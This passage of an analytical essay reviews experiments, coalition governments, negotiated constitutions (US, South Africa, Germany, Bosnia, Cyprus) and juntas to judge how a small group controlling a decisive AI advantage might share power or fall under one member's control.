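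Wendy Wood and colleagues found in a 1994 meta-analysis that minorities have more influence on people's private opinions, and on their opinions about matters only indirectly related to the minority's argument, than on what people say publicly. A determined director might therefore change colleagues' minds gradually without winning many votes at first. Persistence alone seems less likely to let a director capture the group than a veto combined with the right to make proposals. The comparison is crude, though, because participants in the slide experiments had nothing to gain by siding with the minority.

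### One attempt, higher stakes

Most of the economists' subjects played ten or more games and started over each time. The controllers of an AI project might make their most important decision only once, so the early rounds are probably the best guide. In Freer and colleagues' first five rounds, groups lost 20 or 27 tokens compared with always playing safe. In Blinder and Morgan's urn game, the groups' advantage was 3.7% with the early rounds included and 2.3% without them. People seem to handle unfamiliar decisions badly, and deciding together helps a little.

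Participants played for only a few dollars. Larger stakes might make people more careful, which would weaken the case for Freer and colleagues' middle vote. They would also make it worthwhile to bribe or threaten other members or hide information from them, which these games gave participants little opportunity to do. Nunnari assigned vetoes at random. People who have worked for years to reach the top of a government or company may be quicker than the average student to use a veto, although they may also be better at forming alliances against someone else's.

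The short time scale is a bigger problem. Nunnari's games with patient members lasted about five rounds on average, and none of his games went beyond 13. An equal division with an 80% chance of surviving each round has about a one in three chance of surviving five rounds and about a one in ten chance of surviving ten. The experiments can't settle what very patient members would do over hundreds of rounds, which is where Nunnari disagrees most with Sethi and Verriest.

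In one way, these committees resemble an AI-run project more closely than a real parliament does. The software carried out whatever passed, and nobody could ignore a vote or take the tokens by force. The games can therefore show how members might use the rules against one another when enforcement is perfect, but not how often someone would break the rules to take control.

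## The record of coalition governments

Coalition governments test the same ideas with real power, over years rather than minutes. Their members can also leave, which the students in Nunnari's experiment couldn't do.

In a parliamentary system, a cabinet needs a majority of members to support it, or at least not to vote it out. When no party wins a majority of seats, several parties usually negotiate over policies and ministries to govern together. *Taking It to the Extreme* (Kaarbo and Beasley, 2008) reports that more than 70% of Western European governments after the Second World War were coalitions.

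Coalition partners often write an agreement listing what the government will do and sometimes what it will leave alone. Courts don't normally enforce these agreements, so each party relies on its threat to leave. Even so, ministers in a coalition often have less freedom than ministers in a single-party cabinet, because the parties settled many questions before taking office. Disputes they didn't settle can bring the government down. Kaarbo and Beasley cite research showing that coalition cabinets are much more likely than single-party ones to break up over internal disagreements.

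### Fewer reforms, but no standstill

If the distance between the outermost veto players determines how much policy stays fixed, diverse coalitions should pass fewer important laws. Tsebelis tested this in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), using laws and decrees about working time and working conditions in 15 Western European countries from 1981 to 1991. As he expected, governments passed fewer significant laws when their parties were further apart on a left-right scale.

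Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, reports that the most diverse government passed only about one labour law fewer, on average, than a single-party government. The relationship between a government's diversity and the number of labour laws it passed is no longer statistically significant when four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, are excluded. Three of these lasted unusually long and so had more time to pass laws.

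Ganghof also doubts that the test could have refuted the theory. Experts' ratings of parties on a general left-right scale don't show what each party wants from a particular law, so a researcher could always blame a failed prediction on the ratings. What parties want can also change quickly. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand made large cuts too, although they had not favoured lower taxes for the rich. Ganghof attributes this to finance ministers changing their minds about what high rates would achieve. If he is right, a shock can end a deadlock that looks permanent by changing several members' minds at once.

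Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger test in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, counting about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries over roughly 20 years from the mid-1980s. They compared governments within the same country to remove the effect of lasting differences between countries. Across all cabinets, the distance between the outermost parties made no measurable difference to the number of reforms.

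Ideological distance between governing parties mattered in minimal winning cabinets, which lose their majority if any party leaves. As the distance rose from its lowest to its highest value in the data, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to 14. Angelova and colleagues found no such effect in other cabinets. Some of these were oversized, so the remaining parties could outvote at least one partner, and others were minority cabinets that needed opposition votes. Tsebelis had expected every governing party to act as a veto player in any type of cabinet, but in his own data the effect was also significant only in minimal winning cabinets.

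Distance between members therefore seems to slow a group down when each member's consent is necessary, and membership alone doesn't make it necessary. But even the most divided of these cabinets would still pass 14 reforms a year, far from the complete gridlock that is possible in Dziuda and Loeper's model. Governments also introduced about a quarter more reforms in years when the economy shrank. These totals can't show whether any particular provision had become impossible to change, because a government can pass dozens of tax measures while leaving one old bargain alone.

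### More extreme foreign policies

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether coalitions are more peaceful because partners restrain one another, or more aggressive because a small radical party can blackmail the rest. Kaarbo and Beasley thought both sides were making hidden assumptions about what the parties wanted. A small party can also pull a government towards peace, as the German Greens arguably did over Iraq in 2002.

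Kaarbo and Beasley measured both how hostile and how extreme governments' actions were. Their data cover 26,844 newsworthy foreign policy events, from statements of support to military clashes, involving 21 parliamentary democracies between 1966 and 1989. A standard scale rates each event from −10 (most hostile) to +10 (most cooperative). To measure extremity, they ignored the sign, so a −8 and a +8 both counted as 8.

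Israel alone accounted for more than a third of the events and almost two thirds of those involving coalitions, so they analysed the data in three ways:

| How they counted | Extremity of coalitions compared with single-party cabinets | Cooperation of coalitions compared with single-party cabinets |
|---|---|---|
| Every event equally | +0.24 | −0.30 |
| Every country equally | +0.21 | no significant difference |
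| One average for each of 217 cabinets | +0.25 | no significant difference |

Coalitions were more extreme in every version of the analysis, even when Kaarbo and Beasley left out Israel, West Germany and the United Kingdom entirely. But the difference was small, a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Coalitions were also more likely to commit resources rather than just words, though this difference was not statistically significant in the analysis by cabinet.

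It also differs greatly from comparing a group with one person from the same pool. Ten of the 21 countries had only one type of cabinet throughout. Belgium, Israel and the Netherlands always had coalitions, for example, while Canada, Japan and Britain never did. Kaarbo and Beasley adjusted for national power, but many other differences between those countries could affect how they behave abroad.

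Only one of Kaarbo and Beasley's possible explanations involves something like capture, in which a small, radical party gets its larger partner to go along with it by threatening to leave. Another is that weak coalitions seek prestige at home through dramatic action abroad. Coalition parties may also take more risks because voters can't tell which of them to blame. Kaarbo and Beasley can't distinguish between these explanations with their data, and they suggest that group polarisation may also contribute.

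*Explaining extremity in the foreign policies of parliamentary democracies* (2014), a follow-up study, found that coalitions were more extreme when they had more parties and when parliament was weak. Single-party governments were more extreme when parliament was strong. The result for coalitions fits the explanation about blame fairly well, although more parties also means more potential blackmailers. A weak parliament is less able to hold anyone responsible, and the controllers of an AI project might not answer to a parliament at all.

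### Small parties and the issues they care about

Researchers have found that parties' shares of ministries in coalition governments generally match their shares of the coalition's seats closely. This pattern is known as Gamson's law, after the sociologist William Gamson, who had proposed in 1961 that partners would expect shares in proportion to what they contributed. If small partners regularly captured governments, they might be expected to take far more than their share of the ministries.

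Parties' shares of ministries match their shares of the coalition's seats less closely than most researchers thought. A summary from Bocconi University describes a study by Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg of 308 governments in 16 democracies. Earlier methods treated each party's share as independent, although the shares must add up to 100%. Using a method that accounts for this, Martin and Vanberg find that an extra 4% of seats brings only about 3% more ministries on average, which favours small parties. If two equal partners would split the ministries evenly, a party with a fifth of the coalition's seats would get a little over a quarter of the ministries.

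Standard bargaining models, which give an advantage to whoever makes the proposal, don't predict shares this close to proportional. Cox's model in *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law* (2021) comes closer by assuming that no one has a built-in advantage and that everyone who could end the coalition's majority by leaving must join the talks. Nunnari's veto player may therefore do so well because of formal privileges that most coalition parties lack.

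For a small party, which ministries it gets matters more than how many. *Who Gets What in Coalition Governments?* (Bäck, Debus and Dumont, 2011) found that parties in post-war Western Europe tended to receive the ministries responsible for the subjects they stressed in their manifestos. *Party campaign statements and portfolio allocation in coalition governments* (Däubler, Debus and Ecker, 2024) found that what parties emphasise in the last weeks of a campaign matters too. But Greene and Jensen (2016) found that a party's priorities count for less when the partners disagree more.

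Holding a ministry doesn't let a party dictate policy. Angelova and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Martin and Vanberg followed more than 1,000 bills in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. The final laws were closer to a compromise weighted by the parties' seats than to the views of the minister in charge. A small party is more likely to get its way when its partners don't care much about the subject.

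### The religious status quo in Israel

Israel shows how such a party can preserve a bargain for decades. In June 1947 a United Nations committee was in Palestine to consider its future. The leaders of the Jewish Agency, which represented the Jewish community there, wanted that community to appear united, but Agudat Israel, an organisation of ultra-Orthodox Jews, feared that a Jewish state would be secular. On 19 June, David Ben-Gurion and two colleagues wrote to reassure the organisation.

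They promised that Saturday would be the legal day of rest and that state kitchens serving Jews would have kosher food. Each school system could teach according to its conscience, as long as it covered a compulsory minimum that included Hebrew, history and science. On marriage, they promised only to do all they could to meet the needs of religious Jews and avoid splitting the people. They also wrote that the new state would not be a theocracy.

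The letter had no legal force and left many questions open. Coalition bargaining turned it into a lasting arrangement, which Israelis call the status quo. A 1951 law made Saturday the day of rest for Jewish workers, and a 1953 law gave rabbinical courts sole authority over the marriage and divorce of Jews in Israel. Since then, supporters of civil marriage have needed a majority to change the law, so opponents have only had to block one.

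No party has ever won a majority of the Knesset's 120 seats, so every prime minister has needed partners. The larger parties usually cared more about security and the economy, and religious parties supported them on those subjects in return for control over religious questions. Coalition agreements repeatedly promised to preserve the status quo on religion. Agudat Israel itself left the government in 1952 and stayed out until 1977, but the arrangement survived because the more moderate National Religious Party sat in nearly every cabinet from 1956 to 1992.

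The National Religious Party left Israel's governing coalition in 1958 over rules that let people register as Jewish on their own declaration. It returned after the 1959 election with control of the interior ministry, which ran the register. Its minister replaced the rules with ones based on religious law. In December 1976, a ceremony for new fighter jets ran so late on a Friday that some guests could not get home before the Sabbath. An ultra-Orthodox party called a vote of no confidence, and ministers from the National Religious Party abstained. The prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, dismissed them and then resigned, and his party lost the next election.

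A party that leaves a coalition does not always bring down the government. In 1999 the ultra-Orthodox party United Torah Judaism quit Ehud Barak's coalition because the state electricity company had moved heavy equipment on the Sabbath. Barak kept his majority, and his government carried on. Angelova and colleagues cite the political scientist Kaare Strøm for the point that a party's threat to resign is credible when it is pivotal and has good alternatives, but much less credible when the others can govern without it.

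The status quo has changed a great deal, in both directions. The letter did not mention military service, but in 1948 Ben-Gurion let 400 religious students defer it. Menachem Begin removed the limit on numbers in 1977 as part of his coalition deal, and by 2024 more than 60,000 men were affected. In 2014 a government without ultra-Orthodox parties passed a law with recruitment targets and criminal penalties. Those parties returned to government after the 2015 election, and the Knesset weakened the law within months. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the state had no legal basis for exempting the students and had to draft them. In July 2025 United Torah Judaism left the government over the issue, and Shas, the other ultra-Orthodox party, gave up its ministries.

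Jews still can't have a civil wedding in Israel, although polls regularly find that most Jewish Israelis would allow it. But since 1963 the Supreme Court has required the state to register civil marriages performed abroad, and many couples fly to Cyprus to marry. In 2023 the court extended this to weddings conducted online by officials in Utah. Many shops now open on Saturdays, and Tel Aviv has run free weekend buses since 2019.

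This compromise is frozen in some respects but not others. The marriage law has hardly changed, because a coalition that wanted to change it would usually have needed the votes of a party that existed partly to defend it. The exemption from military service grew through bargaining, so a determined small party won new concessions as well as keeping old ones. Most of the loosening came from judges, city councils, shopkeepers and couples outside the cabinet.

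### Without exit or elections

The controllers of a decisive AI advantage might be unable to leave the group and have no voters to face. A small member without a formal veto would then be weaker, since it could no longer bring down the group by leaving, as the National Religious Party did. A member with a veto would be stronger, because it could refuse every proposal without the risk a coalition party takes when it blocks too much, which is an early election where voters may punish it or put the opposition in office.

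Elections also do a lot to keep coalition policy open to change. Angelova and colleagues find that governments pass more reforms when their views are further from those of the governments in the previous four years. The predicted number rises from about 18 a year at the smallest distance in their data to 25 at the largest. Much of the change in these countries therefore seems to come from replacing the people in charge. A board whose members never had to leave would have to rely on persuading those members to change policy.

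Ministers who expect an election within a few years also have less reason to defend a default, whatever they must give up to keep it, than the very patient members in Dziuda and Loeper's model. The coalition figures are therefore better evidence about an AI project in its early years than about a group that has secured its position. Such a group would probably pass fewer reforms than the most divided cabinets in Western Europe.

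An AI that enforced a compromise could also block the ways Israelis got around theirs. It could stop a shop from opening on a Saturday or refuse to register a marriage performed in Cyprus. The founders of an AI project could preserve some workarounds by letting an outside court reinterpret their agreement, but they would have to accept rulings that none of them could veto.

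## Constitutions negotiated between rivals

Coalition agreements usually end with the governments that signed them, while constitutions set rules for later governments that their writers may never belong to. When the writers come from rival camps, they have to bargain over every rule. In democratic politics, constitutional bargaining between rivals is the closest case to the founders of an AI project deciding what their successors can change.

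### How long constitutions last

Most constitutions don't last long. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton studied 792 constitutions in independent countries from 1789 to 2006. They estimate that half end within 18 years and only 19% last 50. Constitutions last longer in rich, stable countries. Brian Christopher Jones found a mean lifespan of 43 years in Western Europe, the United States and Canada.

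Ease of amendment made one of the biggest differences to how long constitutions lasted. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder. Constitutions ratified by voters or an elected convention lasted longer in democracies, but not in dictatorships. Long, detailed constitutions lasted slightly longer than short ones, though Elkins and colleagues had expected the opposite. In their 2009 book, they put more weight on inclusion, giving a life expectancy of 14 years for the least inclusive constitutions and 69 for the most inclusive.

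These are correlations, and countries that were going to be stable anyway may choose easier amendment rules. The end of a constitution can also change less than it seems to. Across 92 features, a new constitution correlates with the one it replaced at 0.53, so a good deal of the old bargain usually survives. (After a year of amendments, a text correlates with its earlier version at 0.98.)

Elkins and colleagues trace most constitutional replacements to a ruler who wants something the constitution forbids. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937. Since the 1990s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia have got around similar limits by amending their constitutions, which therefore survived. Flexible constitutions may last longer partly because they give powerful people what they want. If so, a constitution's long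 life is poor evidence that it prevents capture.

Rigid constitutions seem to fail early because somebody eventually breaks them. A constitution normally has no outside enforcer, so it depends on citizens and officials agreeing that a ruler has broken it and resisting together. If an AI enforced the text so that nobody could break it, rigid constitutions might last at least as long as flexible ones, and founders who wanted permanence would have no reason to make theirs easy to amend.

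### Insurance and deferral

Politicians often create courts that can overrule them. In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, Ginsburg (2002) explains this as insurance. A party that may lose the next election wants a court to restrain the winners, even though the court will also restrain it if it wins. Suppose losing without a court would do a party 10 units of harm, and having a court would do it 3 units of harm whether it wins or loses. The party should want the court if its chance of losing is above 30%.

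A different theory is that dominant parties create courts to make their promises to weaker ones credible. Strong courts should then appear where one party dominates, whereas the insurance theory predicts them where power is evenly divided. Ginsburg's Eastern European data fit the insurance theory, although they cover only 18 countries.

Parties can also misjudge which risks to insure against. In the 1990s, Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party pushed for limits on the president because it expected to do better in parliamentary elections. It won the presidency in 2000, and those limits then hampered its president.

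The other common response to disagreement is deferral, which means leaving a question to later law. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, found that 59% of 981 constitutions did this for at least one of 120 issues. Citizenship was the issue most often deferred. Deferral makes agreement easier and leaves the decision to people who will know more and can correct a mistake by an ordinary vote. In Kenya in 2010, a dispute over abortion nearly defeated a constitution that might have passed more comfortably if it had not addressed the subject.

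Each additional clause of this kind is associated with about a 5% lower risk of replacement, after adjusting for democracy, ethnic divisions and other factors. Vague wording has no such association, possibly because it leaves the question to judges rather than legislators.

Drafters of a constitution can defer a decision and still keep some control over it. Of 81 clauses on who may vote, 58 required the legislature to pass a law and 64 limited what the legislature could enact. The founders of an AI project could similarly leave part of the alignment target to be decided later while ruling out a few options from the start.

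A party that expects to lose power wants to settle a question now and protect the answer from later change, as insurance, while a party that expects to gain power would rather defer the question. A government that hosts an AI project's data centres, and expects to keep them, would therefore have little reason to insure itself against the other members. The others would want protections that are hard to remove, and those protections could remain after the danger has passed.

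### The United States: one protection with a date and one without

An entrenched clause is a rule that is harder to amend than the rest of the document, or impossible to amend. Article V of the American constitution of 1787 contains two examples. One protected the slave trade clause from amendment until 1808, and the other, which has no expiry date, prevents any state from losing its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

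The first protected the slave trade. Southern delegates let Congress regulate commerce by simple majority rather than two thirds, and in return Congress could not ban the import of enslaved people before 1808, even by constitutional amendment. According to some historians whom Ginsburg and Dixon cite, the southerners expected population growth in the southwest to give them control of Congress by then, but the population grew in the northwest instead.

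In 1807 Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1 January 1808, the first day the constitution allowed it. But the deadline had encouraged a rush. South Carolina reopened its slave trade at the end of 1803, and traders landed roughly 40,000 people there over the next four years.

The expiry date applied only to the import of enslaved people. The number of people enslaved in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. The rule that counted three fifths of them towards a state's seats in the House of Representatives had no expiry date, and it ended only after the Civil War.

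The second entrenched clause gives every state the same number of senators and says that no state can lose its equal vote without its own consent. Small states had threatened to leave the convention over this. In 1790 the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest, and by 2020 it had nearly 70 times as many. Voters took over the choice of senators from state legislatures in 1913, but the equal shares have never changed, because each small state would have to consent to losing its equal vote and none has a reason to.

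### South Africa: an interim constitution that ended on time

When South Africa's white government began negotiating an end to apartheid, the African National Congress (ANC) insisted that an elected body write the new constitution. The National Party government feared it would lose the election and all its power, so it wanted the existing parties to write the text by "sufficient consensus", however few votes they might have, as the legal scholar Nico Steytler recounts.

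South Africa's parties compromised by negotiating an interim constitution in 1993, along with 34 principles that the final one had to follow, and leaving the final text to a parliament elected in 1994. That parliament had two years to write the text and needed a two-thirds majority to adopt it. A new Constitutional Court had to certify that the text followed the principles before it could take effect.

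The founders also decided what would happen if the parliament could not reach a two-thirds majority. A text with only a simple majority could go to a referendum, where it would need 60%. If the referendum failed, there would be a new election, and the next parliament could adopt a constitution with 60% of its members. The ANC held about 64% of the seats, so it was short of two thirds but could probably have passed its own text eventually. This gave the National Party a reason to settle, and the principles limited what it could lose by doing so.

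The parliament adopted a text in May 1996. The court rejected it in September, partly because it gave the provinces too little power, and approved a revised version in December. The principles applied to the drafting of the constitution but not to later amendments.

The interim constitution also guaranteed a place in the cabinet to every party with at least 5% of the seats in the National Assembly. This guarantee lapsed after five years, as planned, though the National Party had already walked out in 1996. The losing side was therefore guaranteed cabinet seats only during the transition, and afterwards had to rely on the courts and on winning votes.

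The dispute over land is an example of how deferral worked. The National Party wanted strong protection for property, while many in the ANC thought redistribution was essential. The final constitution protects property and requires the state to widen access to land, but leaves most of the method to legislation. Ministers could therefore move from grants for poor households to a scheme that favoured larger groups and black commercial farmers. In 2021 the ANC failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed to amend the property clause so that the state could take land without compensation. In January 2025 President Cyril Ramaphosa signed an ordinary law that allows this in some cases.

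### West Germany: a provisional text that stayed

In 1948 the United States, Britain and France told the leaders of the western German states to prepare a constitution. The leaders feared making the division of Germany permanent, so they treated the document as a stopgap. They called it the Basic Law and had the state parliaments, rather than the voters, ratify it. Its preamble described a transitional period, and its last article provided that it would lapse on the day a constitution freely chosen by the German people took effect.

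The two largest parties each had 27 of the 65 seats in the council that wrote the Basic Law, so neither could be sure of winning power. They created a strong constitutional court, as the insurance theory predicts, and left the economic system largely open. The Social Democrats, who hoped to win the first election, did not insist on writing their economic programme into a temporary text. They lost the election, and Konrad Adenauer became chancellor by a single vote.

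The Basic Law set no deadline for its replacement. When East Germany collapsed, Germans could legally unify either by writing a new constitution together or by having the East join the existing state under Article 23. The second route was much faster, and the East joined on 3 October 1990. By then the Basic Law had worked for 41 years, and few western politicians wanted to reopen it.

Two thirds of both houses of parliament can amend most of Germany's Basic Law, and they have done so more than 60 times. The main exception is the "eternity clause", which forbids any amendment that would affect human dignity, democracy or the division into federal states. Its drafters put this permanent rule into a document they hoped would be temporary, although a wholly new constitution might still replace it.

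### Bosnia: vetoes without a way out

Bosnia's constitution is an annex to the peace agreement that ended the Bosnian war in 1995. It divides the country into two largely self-governing parts, one Serb and the other shared by Bosniaks and Croats. The presidency has one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb member. Each group has five of the fifteen seats in the upper house and can challenge a law as harmful to its vital interests. In the lower house, two thirds of the members from either part of the country can block a decision.

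These vetoes helped end a war in which about 100,000 people died, and none of the three sides would have signed without protection from the others. But the vetoes also apply to any attempt to remove them. Parliament has amended the constitution only once, in 2009, to settle the status of one district. In 2006 a package of reforms that most of the main parties had negotiated failed in the lower house by two votes.

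The rules also bar anyone who doesn't belong to one of the three groups from the presidency and the upper house. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged this at the European Court of Human Rights and won in December 2009. Bosnia has since held five general elections under the same rules, most recently on 4 October 2026. Shortly before that vote, Slobodna Bosna's *IZRAELSKI LIST O IZBORIMA U BiH* (2026) relayed an Israeli newspaper's report that Jews, who have lived in Bosnia for five centuries, still could not be elected to the presidency. *Bosnia and Herzegovina*, a report by the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE), found that the election was genuinely competitive but that discrimination constrained the system.

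The latest attempt at reform appears to be failing too. In 2025 the government appointed a 12-member group to draft amendments by the following February. It missed the deadline, and in October 2026 its chairman, justice minister Davor Bunoza, blamed the summer, holidays and the election campaign. Bunoza said in Faktor's *Radna grupa za izmjene Ustava i Izbornog zakona BiH zaključuje posao* that the group had two opposing proposals, one based on equal citizenship and the other on the three peoples, and was unlikely to agree.

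Deferring decisions hasn't helped much either. Bosnia's constitution lets the president of the European Court of Human Rights choose three of the nine judges on the country's constitutional court. Since the early 2000s it has allowed parliament to change this by ordinary law, but parliament never has, because ordinary laws face the same vetoes. In November 2026 the Serb leader Milorad Dodik made removing these foreign judges a condition of his party joining the national government, according to Sarajevo Times' *Dodik Conditions Participation in State-Level Government* (2026).

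Most of the changes that got through came from outside. Since 1997 an international official, the High Representative, has been able to impose laws and dismiss politicians. Bosnia got its flag this way in 1998, after its own politicians had failed to choose one. Dodik also wants the decisions imposed by High Representatives annulled. An outside body can break a deadlock only if its own members can agree. DTT-NET's *Bosnia still without high representative amid USA and EU dispute* (2026) reported that the post was empty at the end of October 2026 amid a dispute between the United States and the European Union.

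### What made a deal expire, adapt or harden

| Provision | If nobody agreed on anything new | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US protection of the slave trade | It ended in 1808 | Congress banned imports at once |
| Equal votes in the US Senate | It continued | No change |
| South Africa's guaranteed cabinet seats | They ended after five years | They lapsed |
| South Africa's land reform | The existing law continued, but an ordinary majority could replace it | Several changes of policy |
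| West Germany's Basic Law | It continued | It stayed, with many amendments |
| Bosnia's vetoes | They continued | Almost no change |

The two protections that expired each had an end date, after which their opponents could act without anyone's permission. The people who benefited from the protections had already agreed to lose them when they signed. Adding an end date later would probably have been much harder.

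When the negotiated terms stayed in force by default, whether they became locked in depended on who had to consent to a change. Germany's threshold for amending its constitution is high, but no particular party or state can block an amendment alone. Changes to the states' equal representation in the US Senate, or to Bosnia's power-sharing rules, need the approval of those who would lose from them.

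Calling an agreement temporary had little effect on how long it lasted. Germany's founders called the Basic Law transitional, but it has already lasted longer than most constitutions do. South Africa's interim constitution ended because its founders had set a deadline and a way to break a deadlock. MacAskill's interim arrangement for an AGI project has a deadline. If the required majority fell after a missed deadline, a minority would have less reason to delay, but a large member would benefit from waiting. South Africa limited that danger with principles that a court could enforce.

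### The cases that failed

The best-known constitutions negotiated between rivals are famous because they lasted or because they caused deadlock, so they are a poor basis for general rules. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, find that the United States has few of the features that help constitutions survive. They compare its constitution to Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 although she smoked, drank port and ate plenty of chocolate. Its long survival is an exception, which makes it a poor model for drafters who want a constitution to last.

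Similar designs have also turned out very differently. Nepal, like South Africa, adopted an interim constitution and elected an assembly to write a permanent one within two years. The assembly extended its own deadline several times and dissolved in 2012 without finishing, and a second assembly adopted a constitution in 2015. Iraq's 2005 constitution called for a committee to propose amendments within four months, but forming the committee took nearly a year, and parliament then did not act on its proposals.

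Cyprus is the most useful comparison for Bosnia. Its 1960 constitution gave the Turkish Cypriot minority vetoes much like Bosnia's. A Turkish Cypriot vice-president could veto decisions on foreign policy and defence, and Turkish Cypriot members of parliament could block tax laws. Nobody could legally amend the basic articles. By the end of 1963 the two communities had deadlocked over taxes and the army, the president had proposed removing the vetoes, and fighting had broken out. Turkish Cypriots left the government or were forced out, which left it captured by Greek Cypriots. They have run it alone ever since, under a constitution that is formally still in force.

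One likely reason for the difference is that NATO sent about 60,000 troops to enforce Bosnia's settlement, while the countries that guaranteed the settlement in Cyprus had only small forces there and disagreed about what its terms meant. An AI with the power to enforce a founding agreement would be more like NATO's troops in Bosnia. It could prevent the violence and takeover that followed deadlock in Cyprus, but the members might be left with a deal like Bosnia's for as long as the AI kept working.

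## Juntas and other small ruling groups

NATO's troops enforced a deal in Bosnia that the parties could not have enforced themselves, but a junta has nobody above it to enforce deals among its members. The members command the forces that would do the enforcing, so each is safe only while the others think they would lose or risk too much by turning on him. Juntas and politburos are probably the closest match among real governments for a group with a decisive AI advantage, and many of them end up under one man's control.

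### Why three rivals might leave each other alone

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin work out when such a group holds together. In their model, each member has a fixed amount of power, such as soldiers or money, and nobody can make a binding promise. Any subgroup with more than half of the total power can expel the rest for good, and the remaining members then face the same choice among themselves. Members want most to stay in the group, and next for it to be small, because they share the spoils in proportion to their power.

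Suppose members A, B and C have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them outweigh the third. But if B and C expel A, C has more than half of the remaining power and can expel B. The weaker member of any pair could be expelled in the same way, so they refuse to join, and all three members stay.

Small changes can undo this result:

| Powers | Who ends up ruling | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three | The weaker member of any pair would be next |
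| 3, 4, 8 | The 8 alone | He outweighs the other two together |
| 3, 4, 4 | The two 4s | Neither can expel the other, so they can safely expel the 3 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | The 3, 4 and 5 | Together they outweigh the 10, who would dominate any smaller group he joined |
| 3, 4, 5, with more than two thirds needed to expel anyone | The 4 and the 5 | They have 9 of the 12, but the 5 has too little to expel the 4 afterwards |

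The last row shows a problem with using a supermajority rule to protect members. The higher threshold prevents either member of the pair from removing the other, so the two can safely remove the third. Only a threshold of three quarters or more would protect all three.

The trio also holds together only because its members cannot trust one another. If the 3 and the 4 could sign a pact that neither could break, they would expel the 5, the strongest member. The 3 would then get three sevenths of the spoils instead of a quarter, and the 4 would get four sevenths instead of a third. Either would get less by pairing with the 5. An AI that made promises binding could help rivals avoid a war, but it could also help two members of a project shut out a third.

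Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin find that when members have nearly equal power, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable. A group of nine such members would therefore shrink to seven. Real members don't know each other's strength as precisely as the model assumes, and a coup can fail even when the plotters have most of the guns, so the model can't reliably predict who gets purged.

A voting rule that lets any two of three particular members decide can also be stable. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) looks for rules that a group would never use to adopt a different rule. If members judge alternatives pessimistically and ties favour the existing rule, only three kinds qualify among those it considers. These are the two-of-three rule, dictatorship, and "quasi-dictatorship", in which one member's consent is always necessary but that member also needs the agreement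 of one of the others. Nunnari's committees used a form of quasi-dictatorship, and their veto players gradually gained at the others' expense.

### From first among equals to sole ruler

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin assume that each member's power is fixed, but a group that needs a leader gives one member the means to increase his power. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counts 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them (68%), while popular uprisings removed 11%. A dictator's colleagues are therefore the main threat to his rule, and he shares power mainly because they might remove him.

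Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models how allies' threat of a coup can fail to stop a leader from using his position to take more power at their expense. The allies can't see everything he does, and they may be killed if a coup fails, so they often let small or ambiguous moves pass. Each move that succeeds makes a later coup less likely to work. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies can still credibly threaten the leader and "established" once they no longer can.

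Suppose, for illustration, that a leader needs four successful moves to become established, and each has an 80% chance of going unpunished. About 41% of leaders would succeed. The chance of capture is substantial even though each move looks fairly safe to the leader and not quite worth a coup to his allies.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Power Concentration*, measured how often leaders concentrate power. They scored dictators in 280 regimes every year on eight kinds of behaviour, such as personally controlling the security police, choosing the ruling party's leadership and purging officers without a fair trial. They combined the scores into an index of personal rule from 0 to 1.

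About 41% of first leaders gained personal power in their first three years. How often they did so varied with the group they had to deal with:

| Group behind the first leader | Share of leaders who gained personal power within three years |
|---|---|
| A party that existed before the takeover | 32% |
| No such party | 47% |
| A highly divided military | 54% |
| A more united military | 38% |

Geddes and colleagues think unity matters because a united group can credibly threaten to remove its leader. If the group is divided, he can bargain with each faction separately. The factions then compete for his favour and accept less in return for their support, and each may prefer a small share to being excluded.

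They couldn't observe unity directly, so they counted a military as highly divided if the first leader had been a major or below, or if the regime had come to power through a popular uprising that the army failed to stop. The leader's rank matters because senior officers in a disciplined army don't take orders from a captain. These proxies are reasonable, but countries with established parties or disciplined armies also differ in other ways, so the percentages may overstate the effect of unity.

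Uzbekistan's first president, Islam Karimov, is their main example. The country's most powerful clans backed him because they distrusted one another, and their leaders considered him a puppet. He banned the Communist Party, through which the clans had controlled appointments, abolished the vice-presidency held by his strongest rival, and took control of the security forces. Then he removed clan leaders one at a time, while the others did nothing or took over the property of those he removed. In 1998 he dismissed Ismoil Jurabekov, the most powerful clan leader, but reinstated him after an assassination attempt that people attributed to Jurabekov. The other clans could make no comparable threat. Karimov dismissed Jurabekov permanently in 2004 and stayed in power until he himself died in 2016.

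Early gains in personal power tend to last. First leaders whose rule scored as highly personal during their first three years stayed in office for 14.7 years on average, compared with 7.8 for those with a low score. A country equally likely to get either kind of leader would spend about two thirds of its time under the more personal kind. Leaders who gained little power in the first three years didn't catch up later. For an AI project, this suggests that the rules matter most in the first few years, before anyone has got used to them.

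Power also dispersed again in some of these regimes, often because a leader died. Vietnam's score fell in 1986, when Lê Duẩn died, and China's fell in the 1970s as Mao's health failed. Later leaders gained power more slowly than first leaders, partly because their colleagues had learned what to watch for. An AI that kept enforcing a dead ruler's instructions would remove this chance for power to disperse.

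### Chile's four commanders

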